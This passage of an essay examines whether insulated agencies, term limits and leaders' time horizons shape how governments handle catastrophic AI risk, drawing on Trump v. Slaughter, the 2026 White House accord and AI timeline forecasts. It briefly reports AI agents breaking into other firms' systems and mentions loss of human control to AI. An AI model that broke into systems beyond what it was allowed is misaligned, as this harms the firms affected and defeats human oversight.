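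Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan interviewed people involved in British climate policy and found that the Act had given policy a longer-term direction and that politicians relied on the committee's evidence in debates. Many of the interviewees worked on climate policy, so they may have been inclined to think well of the Act. But it has outlasted several prime ministers from two parties, and it made their failures easier to see.

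The UK's Climate Change Committee still depends on political agreement for its protection. Almost every MP voted in 2008 for the Climate Change Act, which created the committee, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Governments can also weaken such a body without repealing anything. After its chair left in 2023, the committee had no permanent chair for about two years.

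### Commissioners for future generations

Wales has a commissioner who represents people not yet born. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner serves for seven years and can review a public body's decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish a response, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

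The best-known test of the commissioner's influence was a proposed motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, and the Welsh first minister rejected it in 2019. He cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so it is hard to say whether Howe changed the outcome. In a 2020 report on the Act's first years, the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying it but needed to do more to change how they worked. Citizens have had little success using the Act in court. In 2019 a judge refused to hear a case that used it to challenge a school closure, partly because the Act's duties were so general.

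In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons also warn that ombudsmen for future generations might make a government care more about the future without making it better informed, replacing ignorant short-termism with "ignorant and irrational long-termism." A commissioner with a small staff would struggle to judge whether an AI company's safety tests were adequate, however much he cared about people in the next century.

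Israel created a stronger body in 2001. Its parliament's Commission for Future Generations could demand information from the government and could delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, led the commission for five years. When his term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor, and in 2010 it abolished the post. Some members had complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work, so the powers that made it useful also gave parliament a reason to abolish it.

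Hungary's version had more legal protection. From 2008 a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, investigated complaints and took part in court cases about the environment. His election required a two-thirds vote in parliament, which should have ensured support from more than one party. But in 2010 Viktor Orbán's alliance won two-thirds of the seats by itself. It adopted a new constitution and, from 2012, merged the office into that of a general human rights commissioner, making the commissioner for future generations a deputy with weaker powers.

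A two-thirds rule therefore protects an institution only while no single party has two-thirds of the seats. Leaders with an unusually secure hold on power, as Orbán had, are the most able to dismantle it. If security made leaders more patient, we might have expected him to keep the office, but it disappeared. He may still have cared about the future and not wanted an independent critic.

### Trump v. Slaughter

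The United States has relied on independent commissions more than most countries have. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five members who serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, and Congress later gave many other agencies similar protection.

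In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and didn't accuse them of any of the failings listed in the law. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled in her favour.

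On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and enforces about 80 statutes. The majority considered this plainly executive work and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

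Even before the ruling, fixed terms had mostly delayed a president's control of the FTC rather than prevented it. Trump chose a new chair on his first day in office, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two commissioners from each party and an empty seat for Trump to fill, so he would soon have had a majority without firing anyone. Protection from firing mainly kept dissenting members on the commission, where they could see the evidence and object in public. On an AI commission, such members might be the first to warn that the majority was ignoring a danger.

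#### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court treated the central bank differently on the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with a 14-year term, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. She has not been charged with a crime. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while the courts heard her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government's reading of the law would turn her "for cause" protection into at-will employment.

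The narrow decision rested on Cook's right to answer the accusation before losing her job, and it did not settle whether Congress may protect the Fed's governors. The majority in *Slaughter* suggested that the Fed might be special because it follows the tradition of the first national banks. Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia, questions that comparison in Consumer Finance Monitor's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook* (2026). He says those early institutions were banks, while much of what the Fed's board does is regulate banks. If he is right, the case for the Fed's exception is weak, and an AI regulator, which has no such history, could hardly claim the same exception.

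#### The effect on other agencies

The ruling soon affected agencies beyond the FTC. Gwynne Wilcox began her second five-year term on the National Labor Relations Board in 2023 (The New Republic, *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*, 2026), and Trump fired her in 2025. She argued that her board was different because its members act much like judges. On 19 October 2026 the Court declined to hear her case, which left a ruling against her in place (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, 2026). Trump has also fired Democrats from agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

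Federal employees who report wrongdoing may lose protection too. They can take claims of retaliation to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* (2026) warns that a president could now replace the board's members with loyalists. If a government scientist claimed that her superiors had ordered her to pass a dangerous AI model, the officials deciding her case could owe their jobs to the president whose administration she was accusing.

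The courts may extend the president's firing power to officials who don't run an agency. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court would consider Trump's attempt to fire two immigration judges. A decision in his favour could have significant implications for federal workers.

The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that a body which exercises no executive power need not be under the president's control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is one such body. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. Congress could set up a similar office to inspect AI safety work and publish its findings, much as Britain's Climate Change Committee does with emissions. But if Congress gave an agency the power to license AI models or order a company to stop training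 one, the president could almost certainly fire its head.

### AI bodies under the same test

Most public bodies that deal with advanced AI never had the protection that the FTC has lost. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Ministers created it inside a government department without an act of Parliament, changed its name and emphasis in February 2025, and could close it without an act of Parliament too.

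The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar history. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Both bodies have depended on companies to give them access to models voluntarily, so neither can count on companies continuing to cooperate under a new leader.

| | Legal basis | Protection for its leaders | Source of money |
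|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | None in law | Its department's budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | None in law | Its department's budget |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision and the EU's AI Act | None of its own, as it is part of the Commission | The Commission's budget |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | State law | The attorney general, who enforces it, is elected | The state budget |

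None of the four has its own source of income, whereas the Federal Reserve funds itself from the interest on its bonds and doesn't need a yearly vote from Congress. A government can therefore quietly weaken any of the four by giving it too little money to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three agencies. The AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the AI Office does this work. The head of the office is a Commission official without special protection, so the office is not insulated from the Commission. But it is well insulated from any one national leader. A new French president or German chancellor could not change the Act alone, because the Commission must first propose any change, and the European Parliament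 and governments representing most of the EU's population must then agree.

State laws in Illinois and California impose duties on AI developers. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *Slaughter* gives the president no power to dismiss the state officials who enforce the law. But California's legislature could repeal it, and Congress could override both states' laws.

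Laws that require outside audits do not need a protected agency head, since private auditors do much of the checking. But an auditor that depends on a few large AI companies for its income has reason to be lenient with them. A public body still has to decide who counts as an auditor and act on bad reports, so the problem of insulation shifts to the auditors and that body.

### Who answers for an insulated agency

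Insulating an agency may protect the public from a careless leader, but it also makes policy harder for the public to control. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that officials must answer to the president so that he can answer to the people, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If an independent AI agency approved a model that went on to kill thousands of people, voters would not know whether to blame the agency, the president or Congress.

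The majority also thought that independence often makes an agency more obedient to Congress. An AI regulator protected from the president might still depend for its budget on a committee whose chair has a data centre in his district. It would also still be exposed to influence from the companies that employ most of the experts.

Justice Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that the ruling gave the president a power even the English Crown had lacked, according to the National Law Review. Congress had given commissions members from both parties and staggered terms to shield them from short-term political pressure. Bomboy reports that Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, worried that presidents would now control the lawmaking and judicial powers Congress had given these agencies. He wanted to return those powers to Congress and the courts.

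The argument from accountability is weakest for catastrophic AI risk. Voters can't punish a leader who won't run again, and in Healy and Malhotra's study they gave presidents no credit for disaster preparedness. Accountability works better for the everyday harms an AI regulator might cause, such as delaying a useful medical system for no good reason.

### Whether existential risk justifies less democracy

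Porter and Gibbons go much further in arguing against relying on voters. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also badly want to avoid extinction or permanent oppression, since they might belong to the generation that suffered it. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of such catastrophes over the next century is about one in six.

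These people would also know that most voters have little reason to study politics or question their own side's beliefs, and that elections reward quick results. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people who knew this would have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to allow experiments with other systems, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing lawmakers by lot. All other rights, including freedom of conscience, would stay in place, so the argument does not defend rulers like Xi or Putin.

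Porter and Gibbons claim only that it is doubtful whether democracy always keeps the risk as low as possible, and they accept that other considerations might still favour it. They don't dispute that today's democracies generally do better than today's autocracies, though they doubt that elections are the reason. Some untried system might do better still, but the experiments they propose for finding it have a serious problem. As they acknowledge, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system handles it best. Experiments could show only which system makes well-informed, long-term decisions about other things. A failed experiment could also be hard to end if the people it had put in charge did not want to give up power.

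In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and elected government as the best way to manage even the very distant future. One of their arguments is that leaders who need more supporters have more reason to provide public goods. Suppose a leader has 100 units of money to share among his supporters or spend on flood defences worth 1 unit to every citizen. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them 10 units, so he ignores the floods. If he needs 500, he can give each only a fifth of a unit, so the flood defences are the better way to stay in power. Protection from AI catastrophe is also a public good, but the argument applies to it only if supporters notice the protection before they decide whether to keep the leader.

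Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting mistakes bears more directly on rulers for life. They argue that voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy in advance, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people responsible. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will matter more as the future becomes harder to predict, particularly if technology lets dictators live much longer and entrench bad policies. They also point out that someone who expected to live for thousands of years would have strong selfish reasons to care about the distant future, but on their account it is still dangerous to give such a person power that nobody can take away.

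However, an election can't reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Someone has to act on such risks before voters can see that things are going badly, which is the strongest reason for giving an agency some independence from voters.

Goldstein and Salib use a hypothetical example to argue against seizing power for the sake of the future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could end democracy and, with a 20% chance of success, bring about a future worth 50% of the best possible one. If failure leaves nothing, the plan is worth 10% on average. A democracy certain to achieve 45% would be far better, and the group would need a success rate above 90% to beat it. The comparison depends on how likely democracy is to avoid catastrophe. With only a one-in-six chance, democracy would be worth 7.5%, less than the coup, though few people think the danger is anywhere near that great.

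They are also suspicious of the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity spend centuries deciding what it values before taking irreversible steps. An economy growing 3% a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so keeping the world stable for that long would mean suppressing growth, probably by force. A four-year pause on the most dangerous AI systems is a much smaller demand. Even if it stopped all growth, which it would not, the economy would end up about 11% smaller than without the pause.

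A country can have an insulated agency and still keep its elections. Goldstein and Salib count the separation of powers among democratic institutions, and they note that constitutions already put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. Porter and Gibbons observe that courts that can strike down laws limit political equality without insulting anyone. A parliament could let an AI agency halt a dangerous project at once, but keep the power to reverse the decision by a public vote some months later. A leader in a hurry would then have to persuade others, and voters could still remove the people who made the final decision.

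## What leaders with short and long horizons have done about AI risk

Few governments have an AI agency strong enough to stop a leader who wants to move fast, so for now much depends on what presidents and prime ministers decide. Several have already had to choose between slowing AI development and speeding it up. How much their time in office should matter depends first on how soon the danger may arrive.

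### Terms of office and forecasts of advanced AI

Emmanuel Macron must leave office in May 2027 and Donald Trump in January 2029, while most observers expect Xi Jinping to gain another term as party leader, lasting until 2032. The earliest well-known forecasts put a major advance in AI before some of those terms end. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gave this even odds of happening from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

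In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. It also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published the year before, and judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from those of the group's model because he thought it was too confident.

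Other forecasters expect a longer wait, but they are predicting a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that the median expert on the institute's panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition of AGI explains part of the gap.

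| Forecast | Median date | Leaders still in office, on current expectations | Ages that July: Macron, Trump, Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | mid-2028 | Trump and Xi | 50, 82, 75 |
| Lifland, automated coder | mid-2030 | Xi | 52, 84, 77 |
| Metaculus, AGI | 2033 | None, unless Xi takes a fifth term | 55, 87, 80 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050 | None | 72, 104, 97 |

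If Kokotajlo is right, a danger that came with the automated coder would appear while Trump and Xi were both in office, so the American term limit would do little to make Trump ignore it. If the institute's experts are right, the danger would come after nearly every current leader had gone, and abolishing term limits would not change that. Tenure matters most for dates in between, such as Lifland's, which falls about a year and a half after Trump must leave but within Xi's expected term. Of the three leaders, Macron has the least time left in office, but he is the only one who will probably be alive in 2050.

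These forecasts estimate when AI will gain certain capabilities, not when it will cause a catastrophe. An automated coder might do no harm, a weaker system might help terrorists sooner, and a dangerous system might run for years before anything went wrong. The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments, so they suggest how much time a leader has if he does nothing.

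A leader who looks only at the median date could also miss a large risk in his own term. 80,000 Hours compares this to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Suppose AGI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrived. On the Metaculus figures, a leader who stayed until 2033 would face about a 5% chance of catastrophe while in office. One who stayed until 2029 would face about 2.5%, which is still more than any government would accept from a nuclear power station.

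### Biden, Sunak and Macron

Leaders count as patient here only if they give something up. The table shows what leaders did and how much time they seemed to have left when they did it.

| Leader and date | Time left, as it looked then | Main steps | Present cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, October 2023 | Up to five years, if re-elected | Ordered developers to report safety tests | Small: paperwork for the largest companies |
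| Sunak, November 2023 | About a year | Safety summit and testing institute | Small: about £100 million |
| Biden, October 2024 to January 2025 | Under three months | Nuclear statement with Xi, chip export limits, federal land for data centres | Mostly due after he left |
| Trump, January 2025 | Four years | Revoked Biden's order | None |
| Macron, February 2025 | Two years and three months | Paris summit and €109 billion of investment | None |
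| Trump, September 2026 | Two years and four months | Voluntary accord with six companies | None for the government |
| Xi, 2025–26 | Probably until 2032 or later | Emergency planning, safety guidance, targets for using AI | Small: compliance costs for companies |

Rishi Sunak is the clearest example of a leader who acted on AI risk even though he was likely to leave office soon. He had no term limit, but he had to hold an election by January 2025 and his party was about 20 points behind in the polls. In November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. His government also set aside £100 million for the team that became the AI Security Institute.

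That is about £1.50 for each person in Britain. Even a leader who gives little weight to later years can afford a precaution this cheap, particularly if it also gets him television coverage with other heads of government. Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and he left companies free to train and release whatever they liked, so his record doesn't show that he would have accepted an expensive precaution.

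Rishi Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, won a large majority in July 2024 and could expect up to five years in office before facing voters. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 his government had not introduced a bill. It had published a plan to spread AI through the economy. Starmer had more time ahead of him than Sunak but gave less public attention to catastrophic AI risk, though he also had a stagnant economy to revive.

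Joe Biden's AI policy can be compared before and after he gave up his bid for re-election in July 2024. He issued his October 2023 order while he was still running. After he withdrew, he signed a memorandum telling American security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to help test advanced models. In his last week in office, his administration limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, and he opened federal land to data centres. Companies did not have to comply with the chip rule until May 2025, so its costs would have fallen in his successor's term. This fits the worked model, in which a lame duck doesn't mind costs that arrive after he leaves. But the rule was at least as much about staying ahead of China as about safety. Biden had combined those aims since 2023, and his approach changed little when he became a lame duck.

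Macron fits Posner's prediction better. He could not stand again in 2027, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 he focused mostly on investment. In late 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though in early 2025 it did set up its own body for testing AI. However, Macron had also promoted AI in 2018, in his first term, when he could still run again, by announcing a plan to spend €1.5 billion on it. The French constitution bars only a third consecutive term, so he could return to office in 2032, at 54.

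### Trump and the White House accord

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he could count on four years in office. In the worked model, that is just long enough for a leader to accept a one-year delay for a large reduction in risk. Instead, he revoked Biden's order and told officials to remove barriers to American AI. As his term has run down, he has become slightly more willing to accept safety measures, the opposite of what Posner's argument predicts.

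The main result is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document that Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, looking especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives both reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

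An honest auditor could make a real difference, because AI companies have mostly assessed their own safety. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, but until then a company that ignores them risks only embarrassment. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

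The accord does not call for anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." Companies that comply will pay for auditors and may have to delay a release if an auditor finds a fault, while the government gives up nothing. Three days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," CBS News reported.

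Public alarm explains the timing of the accord better than Trump's time horizon does. AI agents from several companies had broken into other firms' systems that year. The Egyptian news site Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Trump formed a task force at the end of September because concern about catastrophic AI risk had become too great for his administration to ignore. Congressional elections were also five weeks away. Trump cannot run again, but his party still faces elections and may have restrained him for that reason.

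Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump wants it to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. In October it warned developers that they must report security incidents or face unspecified consequences. In November, after the elections, its officials advised agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for the next 12 months. That could be a retreat or a sensible way to get companies to admit failures they would otherwise hide. The government's pre-release tests of new models, which began under a June 2026 order, are voluntary.

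Trump's stated position had changed little by 19 November, when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to VOV's *Lãnh đạo Mỹ* (2026), he said AI was almost entirely good but had some bad sides that needed great care, and he opposed regulation that might hold the industry back. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, besides their understanding on military AI, he and Xi reached a wider agreement on guardrails that day. Neither government has published such an agreement.

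### Xi's speeches and safety plans

Xi has the longest expected tenure of these leaders, so he should be the most careful about AI if expecting a long tenure makes leaders careful. He regularly mentions its dangers in public. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. China's national emergency plan, revised that February, includes AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. Guidance that Chinese regulators published in September 2025 names loss of human control as a possible danger, but companies do not have to follow it.

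Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoted China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*, Xi, 2025). He also spoke of a responsibility to future generations, but in the passage about climate change. A year later, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

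Speeches don't commit a leader to act, and most of Xi's also ask for faster progress. In his keynote to business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen (Xi, 2026), he named innovation as one of the things that would make the region prosperous. His government still wants AI devices and agents in use almost everywhere by 2030.

Xi's government has held back some products in a way that the United States has not, by requiring security assessments for many chatbots. He has accepted this drawback mainly to protect the party's hold on power. Nothing he has published suggests that he would delay the most capable systems to lower the risk of a catastrophe.

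### Rivalry, party, advisers and industry

None of these leaders has slowed the development of advanced AI, whatever his time horizon. The simplest explanation is rivalry between states, since each leader thought another country would gain if his own slowed down. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Trump gave America's lead, which he put at a year or more, as his reason for not slowing down.

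A country that is ahead in AI could give up some of its lead to be more cautious. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States could pause for a year and still be level with China or slightly ahead. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, in which case a year's pause would leave the United States about five months behind if China kept going. Disputes over chips and trade also give the two governments reasons to distrust each other that are unrelated to either leader's tenure.

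But rivalry affected all these leaders, so it can't explain why Biden required companies to report their safety tests and Trump cancelled the requirement. Party and ideology explain this better. Trump already favoured speed when he could still run for re-election. In 2019 he signed an order intended to maintain American leadership in AI. In February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, took the same line, telling the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Vance had a much longer political future than Trump, since he was 40 and could be president until 2037 if he won two elections. Ideology explains less in Europe, where Sunak, a Conservative who liked technology companies, did more about extreme risks than either Macron or Starmer.

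Advisers may explain some of the remaining differences between leaders. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run his AI taskforce just after Hogarth, an investor, had published an article calling for a slower race towards very powerful AI. Trump chose David Sacks as his AI adviser, a venture capitalist who thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. It is hard to know how much the film or any adviser changed a leader's mind, partly because leaders tend to choose advisers they already agree with.

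AI companies also influence leaders, though they don't all want the same thing. Cédric O, a former minister under Macron, advised the French AI company Mistral and lobbied against strict rules in the EU's AI Act. NDTV Profit reports that in the United States, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for government guardrails, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slower progress. Trump has argued for light regulation, according to the same report, so he has not simply adopted the leading developers' wishes.

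Companies can also influence a leader through his hopes for a career after politics. In 2025, the year after he lost office, Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. There is no evidence that he had such jobs in mind as prime minister. Still, a leader who will be looking for work in a year or two has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry that a ruler who expects to die in office lacks.

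### How little five leaders can show

The records of these five leaders fit an effect of term limits, but the fit could be luck. Macron and Trump, who could not run again, put the most emphasis on speed, while Biden in 2023, Sunak and Xi, who faced no such limit, at least announced precautions. If two of the five favoured speed for unrelated reasons, there would be a one-in-ten chance that they were the two who could not run again. A researcher could also sort the leaders by expected years in office or by age. With three unrelated ways of sorting them, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by luck is about 27%.

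The pattern also disappears easily. It fails if we add Starmer, who had no term limit and emphasised growth. It also fails if we sort the leaders by expected tenure, because Sunak had the least time and Xi the most, yet both were cautious. Xi belongs with the cautious leaders only if we count emergency plans and ignore production targets.

None of these leaders has yet had a credible chance to lower the risk a great deal by accepting a long delay, which would be the best test of their patience. Sunak could not have stopped American companies from training larger models. Trump and Xi could each slow their own country's companies, but neither can be confident the other would do the same. A leader who declines to pause under those conditions may be impatient, or may think that pausing alone wouldn't work.

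### Whether AI could change how long leaders last

The comparison so far has treated each leader's tenure as fixed. If von Knebel is right that AI could make autocrats more secure in power, they would have more to gain from getting AI first, but also more to lose in a later catastrophe.

Insecure rulers have the most to gain from using AI to stay in power. Suppose a ruler expects four more years in office, and AI would make him secure enough to expect twenty. If he cared only about his time in power, and his only alternative were never to use AI, he would accept any risk of catastrophe below 80%. If AI would instead raise a ruler's expected time in office from twenty years to twenty-five, he would accept only a risk below 20%.

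In the worked model, once the first ruler had won his twenty years, he would wait nearly six years for a later technology to become safer, instead of about one. But he becomes patient only after he has survived the gamble. This would be less dangerous if the AI that made him secure were different from the AI that might cause a catastrophe. Facial recognition, for example, already helps some governments control unrest, and few people think it could cause human extinction. A ruler who became secure with tools like that could wait for more dangerous systems to become safer.

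Some rulers seem to think about both the power AI could bring and the chance of a longer life. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In September 2025 an open microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up him and Xi, both 72, discussing whether organ transplants might let people live far longer, and Xi mentioned predictions of a lifespan of 150 years within this century. The conversation was about medicine and may have been small talk. But if either man expects AI to provide such treatments, he has a personal reason to want it soon, and that reason gets stronger as he ages.

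A president who must leave office on a fixed date cannot legally gain extra years this way. The limit holds because judges, officials and soldiers would refuse to serve a president who ignored it. If AI could do enough of their work, their refusal would matter less, and an ambitious president near the end of his last term might see AI as a way to stay in office despite the constitution.
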